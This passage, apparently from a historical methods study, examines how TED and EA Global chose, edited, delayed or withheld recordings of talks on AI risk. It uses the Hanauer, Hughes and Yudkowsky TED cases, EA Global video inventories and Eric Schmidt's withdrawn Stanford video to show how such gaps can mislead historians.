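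A worried face in the audience is also poor evidence of how people took a particular sentence. With several cameras running, an editor can show the audience at the moment a speaker mentioned extinction. But an editor can also cover a cut with a shot from another moment. Neither Glass nor Mulholland says that TED does this, but the technique is common. Slides may also differ from what the audience saw, if editors have redrawn or animated a chart of AI progress for the online version.

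Posted talks are much more reliable evidence of what the speaker said on the main points. Glass and Mulholland describe removing material and changing the pictures, but neither mentions making speakers say things they never said. A sentence in a posted TED talk is therefore strong evidence that the speaker said it, but a sentence missing from the video may have been cut. More than one version survives of the 2023 TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, so the versions can be compared directly.

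### How TED chooses what to show

Selection begins before the talk is given. In *How we prepare speakers and select talks*, June Cohen, then the executive producer of TED's media arm, described preparing speakers with phone calls, outlines, rehearsals and frank criticism. She said that academics in particular are trained to give impersonal talks, and that TED works to bring out a personal story. If an AI researcher's TED talk opens with a childhood memory, that may reflect TED's coaching more than how the researcher usually argues.

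Her colleague Emily McManus, who edited TED's website, then explained how she picked TEDx talks for it. YouTube had more than 7,000 TEDx talks at the time, and 71 of them, about 1 per cent, had become TED talks. She wanted new research, good storytellers and local speakers with a message for the world. She could not use talks that were under-rehearsed, read from a script or given by two presenters, or talks that duplicated something TED already had.

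The rule against duplicates matters most for a history of AI risk. If TEDx speakers gave one talk about superintelligence in 2010 and thirty in 2016, and McManus took one from each year, TED's website would show no growth in the subject. Her preference for well-rehearsed speakers might also favour professional communicators over working researchers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

In 2012 Chris Anderson, the head of TED, wrote that TED posted one talk a day on its home page, chosen from more than 250 recorded each year at its own conferences and up to 10,000 at TEDx events. If there were 10,000 TEDx talks, the home page had room for about 3.6 per cent of the total. A TEDx talk's absence from the home page therefore means almost nothing, but the absence of a talk from one of TED's own conferences means more, because 250 talks would fit into a year of daily posts.

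Editing a talk did not guarantee its release either. Glass told StudioDaily that TED added about 20 videos a month to its online archive while his editors edited between 50 and 100. Some of the extra videos were probably for other uses or later release, but TED may well hold finished edits that the public has never seen.

On a page about myths, TED responds to some speakers who blamed political bias when their talks did not appear. It says that it is nonpartisan, has no formal ban on any topic, and is no place for "partisan slams and one-sided arguments". TED's *Content Guidelines* for TEDx events include the rule "No political agendas". These rules may treat parties equally and still filter talks by content. A talk explaining how an AI system could deceive its makers would pass easily, but one demanding that governments shut down AI laboratories might look like a political agenda. The rules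 could therefore exclude calls for action more often than descriptions of the danger, though whether they have done so is unknown.

### Nick Hanauer's talk in 2012

In March 2012 Nick Hanauer, a venture capitalist, said at a TED conference that middle-class customers create jobs and rich people like himself do not. TED's staff were unsure whether to post the talk. In early April Anderson told colleagues that it was probably "one of the most politically controversial talks we've ever run", according to Truthdig's *TED Decides Not to Post Income Inequality Talk*. Late that month an organizer wrote to Hanauer that TED wanted to release the talk, but in May TED told him it would not. He gave emails to a reporter, and the *National Journal* published the story on 16 May.

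Anderson replied the next day. His statement disappeared from its original address when the blogging service that hosted it closed in 2013, but Snopes' *Banned TED Talk Nick Hanauer* reproduces much of it. He wrote that the talk was explicitly partisan, that some of its arguments did not convince even people who shared its general view, and that its average audience rating was mediocre. He also accused Hanauer of hiring a public relations firm that had threatened to go to the press unless TED posted the talk. In his view, TED had simply preferred better talks, much as a newspaper turns down an opinion piece.

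Hanauer disputed this. He said that he had received a standing ovation, according to *TED* (2012), a MetaFilter discussion thread. He also told The Blaze (2012) that TED had known his subject months in advance and that he had delivered the talk word for word. He asked why TED had invited him to give the talk if it was too political. The talk could have received both a standing ovation and mediocre average ratings, since Anderson himself said that some of the audience were enthusiastic.

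The emails are more revealing than either side's public statements. Common Dreams, a progressive news site that had little sympathy for Hanauer's complaint of censorship, quotes one in which Anderson told him that TED could not release the talk even if the audience had rated it "a home run", because people would see it as "out and out political" in an election year. By that account, politics alone was enough to stop the talk. Anderson may have stressed politics to spare Hanauer's feelings, but he had no such reason in his April message to colleagues, which was also about political controversy. Most likely, he thought the talk was weak but would have held it back over politics even if it had been good.

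TED posted the video after the story broke but did not feature it on its home page. Hanauer later gave two more TED talks despite the dispute. Snopes concluded that TED had declined to promote the talk and had not banned it. That distinction matters to a charge of censorship, but either way a historian would not have had the video if Hanauer had kept quiet.

### Coleman Hughes's talk in 2023

At TED's 2023 conference, the writer and podcaster Coleman Hughes argued that people and governments should try to treat everyone without regard to race. TED posted the talk, but in *Why Is TED Scared of Color Blindness?* Hughes accused TED of trying to suppress it. *TED stiffs Coleman Hughes for conveying a message ideologically unpalatable* (2023), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, takes his side and quotes his account at length.

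Hughes wrote that Anderson contacted him the day after the talk to say that it had upset a group of Black employees. TED then considered not posting it, and later proposed a single video combining the talk with a moderated conversation. They agreed that TED would post the talk alone and publish a debate between Hughes and the columnist Jamelle Bouie at least two weeks later. The talk appeared on 28 July. By 17 August it had 73,000 views on TED's website, while the five talks released around it had between 460,000 and 787,000. Hughes also said that TED put the talk on YouTube only after he asked about it.

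Anderson replied in The Free Press' *Adam Grant and Chris Anderson Respond to Coleman Hughes* (2023), calling Hughes's article "a reasonably accurate description of what happened". He said he had overruled some of his staff, who had pressed him not to post the talk. He denied censorship, pointing out that anyone could watch the talk and that quite a few others from the same conference had not yet appeared. He said the neighbouring talks had gained viewers from TED's daily podcast, whose separate curators had not chosen Hughes's talk, and that TED understood YouTube's algorithm no better than anyone else did. His letter did not address the claim about the delay on YouTube.

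Anderson and Hughes agreed about the pressure from staff and about the debate. Anderson had little to gain by admitting either, so historians can rely on both points. The two disagreed about why so few people watched, and the view counts cannot settle that because either explanation would lead to low numbers. View counts are therefore a poor measure of how much the public cared about a talk. One warning about AI might draw a tenth of another's audience because a podcast team passed over it.

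After Hughes gave the talk, TED also asked the psychologist Adam Grant for a confidential assessment of it. Grant replied that a review of 296 research findings posed a major challenge to Hughes's argument. Hughes thought the same review supported him, because it linked colour-blindness to less prejudice and stereotyping. Grant accepted that link but said that the approach failed to protect people from discrimination. The choice of expert could matter even more for talks on AI risk, since eminent computer scientists disagree about whether the danger is real. TED has not said how often it seeks such reviews or what happens to the talks reviewed.

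Both disputes are known because the speakers could publicize them. Hanauer had money and access to reporters, and Hughes had a podcast and a publication willing to print his side. Both talks are now online, so they are unusual cases for judging the talks TED left out. If TED didn't post a little-known computer scientist's warning about AI, the scientist might never complain in public, and the only trace of the talk could be a line in the conference programme.

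## Comparing the versions of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TED talk

Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk on AI at TED's 2023 conference reached viewers first on the conference's own website, then on the YouTube channel of an Indian TEDx group, and finally on TED's public site. The talk is short and has no slides, so it is a convenient case to work through in full.

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a biography by the publisher Hachette Book Group, calls him a founding researcher of AGI alignment, which it describes as the study of how smarter-than-human intelligences think and pursue their goals. In the talk, he said that he had more or less founded the field two decades earlier and that he considered himself to have failed.

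Yudkowsky told the audience he had learned on Friday that he needed to be there. He presumably meant 14 April, three days before the conference opened in Vancouver. According to MediaPost's *TED's Chris Anderson*, a commentary by an audience member, Anderson said on stage that TED had invited the next speaker just days before, to add an even more urgent voice. VC Cafe puts the invitation a week before the conference, which is probably a little too early. It also reports that Yudkowsky read the talk from his phone. If so, he had a written text, and if he kept it, it would show what he meant to say before any editing.

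Yudkowsky had little more than a weekend to prepare, while other TED speakers have had much longer. Strickler, in *Some things are worth the wait*, describes writing 18 drafts in the weeks before his event. Yudkowsky's talk is therefore probably closer to his usual way of arguing than most TED talks are to their speakers'. His place on the programme is weak evidence of how common his views were, since Anderson wanted him for contrast.

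Yudkowsky argued that nobody understands how modern AI systems work, that companies will eventually build one smarter than people, and that nobody has an engineering plan for surviving it. He guessed that such a system was at most two more breakthroughs away, each the size of the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. He said he couldn't predict how humanity would lose to it, just as he couldn't predict a top chess program's moves, but he could predict who would win. He wanted an international ban on large AI training runs, enforced even at the risk of war, but did not expect to get it. Anderson then questioned him on stage.

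### From Vancouver to YouTube

Yudkowsky probably spoke on Tuesday 18 April, but even a press report from the next day leaves the date in doubt. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) mentions a show of hands about AI on Tuesday but later refers to "Monday's talks".

A live recording went up on the conference website behind a paywall. Nearly three weeks later, a copy appeared on the TEDxKanke YouTube channel under the title "Unleashing the Power of Artificial Intelligence". On 7 May, the LessWrong user bayesed (2023) shared the link in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* and quoted a tweet in which Yudkowsky said a TEDx account seemed to have posted his "Sudden Unexpected TED Talk" early. The channel soon made the video private, but an unofficial mirror kept circulating. TED released the talk on 11 July as "Will superintelligent AI end the world?" TED's dated list of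 talks gives the running time as 10 minutes 29 seconds, including Anderson's questions.

The TEDxKanke copy appears to have been the conference's live recording, but nobody seems to have confirmed this by comparing the files.

The recording's location led several viewers in the LessWrong discussion to mistake it for a TEDx talk, and one thought it was perhaps the worst they had seen. Others worried that strangers would take it less seriously if they made the same mistake. Somebody then settled the matter by ordinary external criticism, pointing out that Yudkowsky was on the TED2023 programme and that the dates matched.

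Another viewer thought the talk was much better than Yudkowsky's other appearances and credited TED's editing and coaching. If the copy was the live recording, TED's editors had not yet worked on it, and there had been hardly any time for coaching.

The title was a bigger problem than the location. "Unleashing the Power of Artificial Intelligence" sounds like a talk about the benefits of AI, and the description underneath was a biography of the speaker. A researcher who sorted videos by title would have grouped this talk, which predicted human extinction, with talks that were enthusiastic about AI.

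TED's own title is much closer to the content, but it phrases his prediction as a question. In its YouTube description, which Video Highlight's *Will Superintelligent AI End the World?* reproduces, TED wrote that superintelligent AI "could probably kill us all", whereas Yudkowsky said in the talk that he expected everyone to die. TED didn't soften every warning, since it called another talk from the same session "The urgent risks of runaway AI — and what to do about them".

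A talk may also have more than one official title. On 9 November 2023, a TEDx site in Estonia listed a talk by Liv Boeree as "The deadly trap that could create an AI catastrophe", on a page headed *The secret perks of driving electric*. TED lists the talk she gave at its AI conference that year as "The dark side of competition in AI". Either TED changed the title or it used different ones on different sites. Either way, a historian who wants to know how a talk was presented at its release needs a page saved at the time.

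When the YouTube copy went private, links stopped working, and one later reader asked whether somebody had removed the talk. The comments stayed up, and anyone who reads them today beside the official video will naturally assume that the commenters watched that video.

Those comments are also evidence about the copy that disappeared. Commenters described uneasy laughter and an enthusiastic standing ovation, and one complained about nanotechnology and jargon such as "squiggle maximizer". In the released version, molecular squiggles and tiny machines come up only in Anderson's questions and Yudkowsky's answers, so the early copy probably included that exchange too. Most of the commenters already knew Yudkowsky's work, so they are a poor guide to how the public received the talk.

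### What people quoted from the talk

Before the copy appeared on YouTube, people who had not paid to watch the conference knew the talk through reports. These included Cool Hunting's *TED 2023* (2023) and *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI* (Leberecht, 2023), an essay that an attendee wrote the following week. A historian can compare the quotations in these reports with a transcript that somebody made with Whisper and posted online, though that person did not say which version of the video they used.

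| Report | Words attributed to Yudkowsky | Nearest words in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | "I suspect we could figure out" | "I expect we could figure it out" |
| MediaPost | "I think we all end up dead" | "everyone is already dead" |
| Cool Hunting | "with the gravitas we need" | "the level of seriousness that would be required" |
| Leberecht | "We're all going to die" | The same, after "If we actually try to do this in real life" |

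The third difference looks like a reporter's paraphrase, because "gravitas" and "seriousness" occupy the same place in the argument. Leberecht reports the words correctly but omits the condition that precedes them. The omission matters less because Yudkowsky then said he expected the condition to be met and everyone to die.

"Suspect" is harder to explain. MediaPost also has it, so two reports disagree with the transcript, and Whisper may have misheard the word. But the two reports may not be independent. MediaPost also has the phrase "superintelligent AI could probably kill us all", and VC Cafe has nearly the same phrase. It isn't in the transcript, but it appears word for word in the description that TED later put on the video. Both writers had most likely seen a summary that TED circulated during the conference, and "suspect" could have spread in the same way. Playing the sentence in the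 released video would probably show which word Yudkowsky used, because nothing in TED's accounts of its editing suggests that editors replace individual spoken words.

The sentence about ending up dead can't be checked that way. MediaPost may have combined two of Yudkowsky's remarks, or TED's editors may have cut a sentence he said. The first seems much more likely, but only the live recording could rule out the second.

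The transcript has a larger gap, because it stops when Yudkowsky thanks the audience, 5 minutes 42 seconds into the video, and omits nearly half the running time. In the missing part, Anderson asked whether anything would be justifiable to stop AI. Yudkowsky replied that the task needed governments and international agreements, that he had not proposed violence by individuals, and that such violence would not work. Someone who reads only the transcript will see his willingness to risk a war but not this answer.

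A separate transcript of the questions, made from YouTube's captions, has at least one doubtful word ("scrutable"). Video Highlight's summary also covers the questions, but it treats Yudkowsky and Anderson as one speaker. It says Yudkowsky concluded that the world needs an international reckoning over AI, but Anderson used that phrase when he closed the conversation.

### How to compare two recordings

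Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the live recording with the version TED released. The two versions may well have the same wording, since the talk was short, Yudkowsky was reading it, and there may have been little to cut.

Comparing the versions first requires a live recording of known origin, ideally a copy from the conference site. The unofficial mirror could serve, but an anonymous uploader may have trimmed or converted the file, so researchers need to check its source before attributing any difference to TED.

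The researcher should then transcribe both recordings with the same speech recognition software and settings, and use a text comparison program to line up the words. Some differences will be transcription errors, so the researcher must check each one against both recordings. The software may also leave out "ums" and false starts, so the transcripts can match even where an editor has cut these from one recording.

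Timings catch many of these silent cuts. For any word that occurs in both recordings, let

offset = time in the live recording − time in the released version.

The two recordings are in sync while the offset between them stays the same. Suppose the word "Stockfish", the chess program, comes at 3:20 in the live recording and at 3:05 in the released version, an offset of 15 seconds. The word "moratorium" comes at 4:50 and 4:31, an offset of 19. (These times are invented.) The released version has lost four seconds somewhere between the two words. If the transcripts agree over that stretch, the editor took out a pause, some laughter or a stumble. If the offset falls, the editor added or lengthened something. If it drifts steadily, one file is playing slightly faster than the other, which can happen when someone converts a video.

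Cuts and additions of equal length can cancel out, so it is better to check the offset every few seconds than only at the end.

Total running times are much less useful. TED's list gives the released talk's length as 10:29, while the AI playlist on TED's website gives it as 10:32. A spoken qualification could fit in those three seconds, but Alexandr Wang's talk from the same session is also four seconds longer in the playlist, and Tom Graham's talk on deepfakes is three seconds longer. A title card or a different way of measuring would explain all three differences.

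The comparison should include a separate log of laughter and applause, with the start and length of each burst. Some viewers of Yudkowsky's talk thought the laughter was nervous, while others thought he was making jokes. If an editor shortened a laugh by two seconds, it might support a different reading. The standing ovation is worth timing in both versions for the same reason.

The log should also record every camera change. If the live recording stays on Yudkowsky during a sentence and the released version shows a worried listener, the researcher can look for that listener elsewhere in the live recording to find out what they were reacting to. This won't always work, since the live recording has only the shots the crew chose on the day.

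After listing the differences, the researcher can sort them by what they affect. Removing an "um" changes how confident the speaker sounds, but removing "my wild guess is", which Yudkowsky said before his forecast about breakthroughs, would change the claim itself. For a study of his argument, only cuts that change a claim would make the released version unreliable to quote.

### Whether the delay shows reluctance

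TED took twelve weeks to release the talk. Given how it had handled Hanauer, TED might have been reluctant to publish a speaker who wanted to ban large AI systems by force. The other talks from the conference allow a rough test of this suspicion.

Six people spoke in the session on AI, including the cognitive scientist Marcus, who confirms this in *TED, AI, and the test of time* (2024). The table gives the speaking order that Cool Hunting reported and the month TED lists for each talk.

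| Order | Speaker | Subject | Posted (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Demonstration of ChatGPT | April |
| 2 | Yejin Choi, University of Washington | AI's lack of common sense | April |
| 3 | Gary Marcus | Misinformation and the need for a global regulator | May |
| 4 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Human extinction | July |
| 5 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | AI in war | July |
| 6 | Sal Khan, Khan Academy | AI tutors | May |

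Yudkowsky's talk was the last of the six to appear. On its own this means little, because in a random order any speaker has a one in six chance of coming last. The talk listed immediately before his was by Wang, a company head with nearly the opposite message, who argued that the United States and its allies must adopt military AI faster than their adversaries. His talk took just as long to appear, which is odd if TED was holding back Yudkowsky's because of its message. Marcus's warning was online in May, so an alarming subject didn't always mean a long wait.

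TED had ordinary reasons to post some talks first. Brockman demonstrated ChatGPT features that the public could not yet use, and such a demonstration is out of date within months.

The release dates of other TED2023 talks also suggest that a late release need not mean TED was nervous about a talk. The list includes at least 52 talks from the conference, and Yudkowsky's was the 33rd to appear. The list gives only months, but it seems to be in order of release. At least 20 of the 52, or 38 per cent, therefore came out when his did or later. TED did not post two talks on AI and art until August, or an uncontroversial talk consisting of nature photography until November.

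TED also added Yudkowsky's talk to its AI playlist after releasing it. In October 2023, TED posted Max Tegmark's "How to keep AI under control", from a separate conference on AI, before several TED2023 talks that were still unreleased after six months. By then, at least, TED was willing to give priority to a talk on the dangers of AI.

All of this fits ordinary scheduling, but Coleman Hughes's talk at the same conference shows a serious weakness in the test. TED posted his talk over the objections of some of its staff, about fourteen weeks after the conference and 39th on the list. A talk about building with mud and trash came out even later. Hughes's talk is the one case where reluctance is on record, yet its delay looks no more unusual than Yudkowsky's, so a researcher who had only the dates would have passed over both.

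Release dates could still reveal a strong bias, for example if TED had released every talk that warned of extinction after six months and every other talk after one month. To detect a milder bias in the handling of a single talk, a historian would need something like the emails in the Hanauer case, and no such emails about Yudkowsky's talk are known.

The delay between a talk and its posting is also easy to overlook. TED's page for Marcus's talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), is dated April 2023, the month of the conference, although the talk went online in May. A historian who dated Yudkowsky's talk by its upload to YouTube would place it in July, and might think he dismissed a six-month moratorium long after it was proposed, when the open letter proposing it was still recent at the time of his talk in April.

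## What lists of conference talks reveal about selective posting

Release dates exist only for recordings that were released. To find talks whose recordings never were, a historian can copy out a conference programme, search for a recording of every item on it and try to explain each gap. The work is slow but needs no special access.

EA Global is a good conference series to check for selective posting. It is for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, many of whom regard AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity. *Effective Altruism Global*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Elon Musk among past speakers. According to the page, last edited in 2022, most of the talks have recordings and many have full transcripts.

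### Taking the inventory

A conference programme is an imperfect record of who spoke. Organizers usually write it before the event, so a listed speaker may have cancelled, and some speakers are never listed. The organizers of AI for Animals, a 2025 conference in Berkeley, found that some of their speakers preferred to stay off public schedules. If such a talk also has no video, a historian comparing the programme with the posted recordings can't tell that it is missing.

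The historian must also decide what counts as a talk. AI for Animals had about 80 sessions and put 32 of them (40 per cent) on YouTube. But the 80 included workshops, meetups and office hours, which hardly anyone films. The organizers listed 21 featured talks, of which 11 (52 per cent) have a link to a video. Either figure is defensible, but a historian who compares two conferences has to use the same rule for both.

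The next step is to classify each gap, once it is clear that the talk took place.

| Type of gap | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Not recorded | A statement that cameras covered only certain rooms, or a rule against recording |
| Recorded but unposted | A live stream, a camera visible in an attendee's photograph, or an organizer's remark that footage exists |
| Posted, then removed | A dead link, an old playlist, or comments from people who watched the video |
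| Unknown | None of these |

Historians should label each gap "unknown" until evidence supports another label. Otherwise, their opinion of the organizers could easily decide doubtful cases, because "not recorded" is the innocent explanation and "unposted" the suspicious one.

Each search also needs a date, because talks that seem to be missing may not have been posted yet. In August 2025 Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, commented on *A reflection on EA Global London* (Harling, 2025), a post by the head of the programme. He said he could find June's London talks on YouTube but none from February's Bay Area conference. A member of staff replied that processing had been delayed and that the videos would be up within days. By 2 September, Aaron Bergman's *EAG Talks*, an unofficial podcast made from the videos, included Bay Area talks.

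### The 2015 conference in California

Jeff Kaufman spoke about global poverty at EA Global in 2015 and published an index of its videos, *EA Global Videos* (2015), on 16 November that year. The videos were then on a Vimeo channel called Cyperus Media, where someone looking for the conference would have had trouble finding them. (A similar index exists for the Singularity Summit, an earlier series.)

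If each panel and each separately listed talk counts as one item, the index has 48 items. Kaufman marks nine of them, or 19 per cent, as missing:

- a panel on superintelligence;
- a session on how to make a difference in existential risk, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Nate Soares, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Victoria Krakovna;
- separate talks by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Geoff Anders, Cotton-Barratt and Matt Wage;
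- sessions on intellectual disagreement, life as an effective altruist, and career mistakes.

Kaufman doesn't explain any of these nine gaps, so their causes are unknown. With nine talks missing, the worst-case range for the share of the programme's talks that have any given feature is 19 percentage points wide.

None of the 48 is marked as audio only. The loudspeaker icons that Kaufman added beside most entries in August 2016 link to audio versions of the YouTube videos. Three entries, for Jeff Brown, Jeff Sebo and Amanda MacAskill, have neither an icon nor the word "missing". Kaufman had moved "most of" his links from Vimeo to YouTube in May 2016, so these three talks had probably not reached YouTube. A historian who searched only the official channel at that time would have found 12 gaps instead of nine.

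### The missing panel

The superintelligence panel is the most serious loss. On 1 August 2015 Daniel Dewey, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, moderated a discussion between Russell, Bostrom, Musk, and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Dewey had asked for questions beforehand in a forum post, *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI question*. One person asked why there was so little discussion of how to regulate, delay or stop AI development. Another asked whether governments should start coordinating on AI safety. A third doubted that an AI as capable as the world's AI researchers would cause a sudden leap in progress, since those researchers had not caused one.

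Dewey, the moderator, promised to use a selection of the questions. The post is therefore good evidence of what effective altruists wanted to ask in 2015, but it doesn't show which questions he asked or how anyone answered. Musk's and Russell's views on stopping AI development would be especially useful to compare with what they said later.

A forum user called Xerxes asked for the video in two discussion threads that autumn, and the thread under the Effective Altruism Newsletter (2015) contains no reply. Kaufman still marked the panel as missing in his last update, in August 2016. No later release is known, though a copy may well exist.

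Without a video, readers relied on the press. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) records that Dylan Matthews of the news site Vox attended the conference, which ran from 31 July to 2 August at a Google campus in Mountain View. He thought the movement was drifting from global poverty towards fears of an AI apocalypse, according to a summary in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015). Attendees had told him that reducing AI risk mattered enormously however small the chance of success. A forum post, *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, objected that MIRI had rejected that argument years earlier. Both could be right, since attendees may make arguments in conversation that MIRI rejects. The video would at least show whether anyone made the argument on stage.

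### What the organizers say about cost and consent

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA Global, has explained some of its later choices, mostly when people asked where a video was. To cut costs, it recorded fewer talks than usual at some of its 2023 conferences, though still more than 100 over the year. It did not say how many talks there were in total, so the share it recorded cannot be calculated. When a forum reader proposed that volunteers film the remaining talks on their phones, staff replied that this would take a fair amount of work and produce poor videos that few people would watch. But they had recorded audio of most talks at that year's Boston conference and planned to have many of them written up.

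That reply shows that saving money involved a judgement about audiences. If organizers can film only some rooms, they have reason to choose the talks most people will want to see. The cost of a camera crew can then affect which subjects are recorded, even if nobody objects to any of them.

Speakers can also keep a talk offline. *2022 EA conference talks are now live* (Nathan and Darnell, 2023) announced a batch of videos, and a reader asked about talks from Rotterdam. Darnell answered that the local team was still processing them and getting permission from speakers. Later in 2023, staff said they had to review footage from an online conference and confirm with speakers before releasing it.

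There is no known public account of an EA Global speaker refusing permission, but a refusal would leave little trace. In a set of interviews with 97 AI researchers, about one in seven transcripts stayed private for lack of permission, which gives a rough idea of how common refusals might be.

Refusals should block a larger share of panel recordings than of single talks, because any one panellist can prevent release. If each person independently refuses one time in seven, a five-person panel has a 46 per cent chance of being released. At that rate, about five of the 37 single-speaker items on Kaufman's list and between three and four of the eight joint discussions should lack recordings. The actual numbers are five and four.

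The striking fit is weak evidence that refusals caused the gaps. People who agree to speak on a stage at Google are probably less shy of publicity than people who give research interviews. Panels are also harder to film and need more microphones, which could produce the same pattern. Three items with eight or more presenters each also survive: two rounds of updates from organizations and a set of community talks. An editor could have cut a reluctant presenter from these without spoiling the rest, but it is equally possible that nobody refused.

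There is less evidence for 2024 to 2026. Harling links to "all the talks we recorded" at EA Global London in 2025, which suggests that the organizers posted every recording and that any missing talks were not filmed. He also reports that the conference was the most cost-effective EA Global in several years, at about $850 per attendee after income, so the organizers were still under pressure to save money.

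### Transcripts and audio feeds

Official transcripts have become much rarer. The Centre publishes talks on the forum through an account called EA Global, which has 383 posts, but nine of its ten newest are at least five years old. Some speakers began to post their own texts, so counting only the official posts would wrongly suggest that the record nearly stopped around 2021. For example, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, posted "Will AI end everything?", from the 2023 Bay Area conference, under her own name.

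The dates on the official account can also be misleading. Its entry for a talk by Tyler Alterman is dated 28 August 2015, but the account was created in December 2018. Somebody must have backdated the entry, so its date doesn't show when the talk became available on the forum.

Unofficial podcasts make the talks easier to hear. Bergman's feed has 214 episodes, but its entries link to YouTube, so it has the same gaps as the official channel. An older volunteer project, described in *EARadio more EA podcasts*, took "much of" its content from online videos. The rest is worth checking because it might include audio of a talk whose video was never released or is no longer available.

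### Safe subjects or ordinary accidents

One explanation for the gaps is that organizers prefer to post introductory and uncontroversial material. Kaufman's list gives this some support. The opening and closing speeches, the introductions and the organizations' updates are all online. Two of the three sessions plainly about existential risk are missing, compared with only 7 of the other 45 items. The existential risk sessions were therefore posted at about 0.4 times the rate of the other items (the selection ratio).

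Three sessions are very few, though. If nine of the 48 items had gone missing at random, at least two of these three would have been among them about 9 times in 100. Snyder-Beattie also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and if his missing talk is counted as a fourth item on existential risk, the chance that at least three of the four would be missing falls to about 2 in 100. But Kaufman lists his talk under biology and technology, without a title. The strength of the finding therefore depends on how the historian classifies one talk that nobody can watch, which is a good reason to set the categories before checking which recordings are missing.

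The surviving talks are evidence against a preference for safe material. Bostrom's "Astronomical Stakes" is online, as is a panel on the media that included Matthews, the conference's best-known critic. The missing sessions on careers and on life as an effective altruist were very unlikely to alarm anyone. More recent choices fit this pattern. When the Centre announced its 2023 videos, it highlighted a talk by Ethan Perez on power-seeking tendencies in AI systems. Bergman's feed includes a talk by Tom Davidson, who argues that AI could enable a single person to take over the world.

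Money, room size and equipment explain the missing recordings from later years better than those from 2015. The Centre has said that cost reduced its filming in the later years, but four of the nine items missing from 2015 belong to sessions from which other talks survive. Wage's talk is missing, for example, while the two listed with it are online. A small room or the lack of a camera would normally affect the whole session, whereas a failed file, a cancelled talk or a speaker's refusal could affect just one talk.

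Room size doesn't explain the missing video of the superintelligence panel either, since the panel included Elon Musk, the most famous speaker at the conference. Jacquelline Fuller of Google.org gave a featured talk just before it, according to *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a reply to Matthews, and her video survives. If both took place on the same stage, a camera was there shortly before the panel. The camera may have failed, or the organizers may have agreed not to film Musk. Bostrom seems to have had no general objection to being filmed, since his talk is online.

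A longer series of inventories could show that talks on one subject go missing more often than others, but not whether anybody intended this. If organizers film only the main hall and schedule famous people worried about AI there, their channel will fill with warnings even if they never chose to promote them. An organizer could also suppress one embarrassing talk without noticeably changing the totals. Evidence of motive has to come from people's words, as it did in the Hanauer case.

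### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Some organizers stated their reasons for limiting what was shared. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a gathering of AI researchers, economists and lawyers, with no media present. To encourage candour, the organizers promised that nobody's talks or statements would be shared without permission. They called this the Chatham House Rule, but it was stricter than the usual rule, which lets people repeat what they heard as long as they don't identify the speaker. Because the promise restricted only sharing, private recordings could exist.

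*Slides online from The Future of AI*, a LessWrong post, notes that the conference became public only after it had ended. The Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) says that most speakers had posted their talks, but the programme links only to slides, which are available for 13 of the 17 talks. The exceptions are the talks by Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the law professors Ryan Calo and David Vladeck. These four speakers may have refused permission or may not have used slides.

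Nothing comparable survives from the panels. Slides by Bostrom, Bart Selman and Jaan Tallinn remain from a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, but there is no record of the discussion that followed. The panellists included Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, who might have been expected to disagree about how to proceed.

Even the attendance needs checking. A LessWrong reader couldn't find the writer Sam Harris on the list of participants, but the caption to the institute's group photograph names him. According to the caption, someone added the photographer, Anthony Aguirre, to the picture afterwards.

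Pressenza, a news agency, published an article saying that most AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. The claim is plausible, because the programme included a session on how and when human-level AI might arrive. But the slides cannot show how many people guessed, what they understood by human-level AI, or whether they answered by raising their hands in front of colleagues.

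Musk, Russell and Bostrom appeared together again in January 2017, on a superintelligence panel at Asilomar in California. The philosopher David Chalmers also took part and thought that the panel "didn't really work". A video is available through his page *conversations, debates, and panels*, and it shows that all three men were willing to discuss the subject on camera by then. The video is a poor substitute for the two sessions from 2015, because each of them could have changed his mind during two years of progress in AI.

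## Reported cases of talks withdrawn or never preserved

An inventory can show that a recording is missing but seldom why, so historians depend on cases in which somebody explained what happened. One is Eric Schmidt's conversation with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at Stanford University, which was online for at most about two days.

### Eric Schmidt at Stanford

Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a guest on Brynjolfsson's course about AI and the economy. The course syllabus, *The AI Awakening* (Brynjolfsson, 2024), lists the session for 9 April under the title "The Age of AI". Stanford posted the video on YouTube eighteen weeks later, on 13 August.

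Asked why start-ups such as OpenAI were ahead in AI, Schmidt said that Google had decided that going home early and working from home were "more important than winning". Royle (2024) reported the remark in *Fortune* early the next morning. The video had more than 40,000 views by that Wednesday, according to a follow-up by Royle (2024). "I misspoke about Google and their work hours," Schmidt wrote in an email to the *Wall Street Journal* the same day, adding that he regretted the error. He also told the paper that he had asked for the video to be taken down, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt advised students to steal TikTok’s IP*. The video was gone by Thursday evening.

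Speakers rarely admit to such a request, so this case is unusually well established. Schmidt's motive is less certain. He may well have thought he had been unfair to Google. Grapevine's *Eric Schmidt Walks Back Claim Google Is Behind on AI*, an unsigned news summary, reports that both companies had required staff to be in the office three days a week since 2022. But he had also advised the students to steal TikTok's intellectual property and "clean up the mess" later, as *Fortune*'s headline put it. *Fortune* published that story after the video was gone, but Schmidt could have foreseen the trouble, and it would have been easier to apologize for his remarks about office hours.

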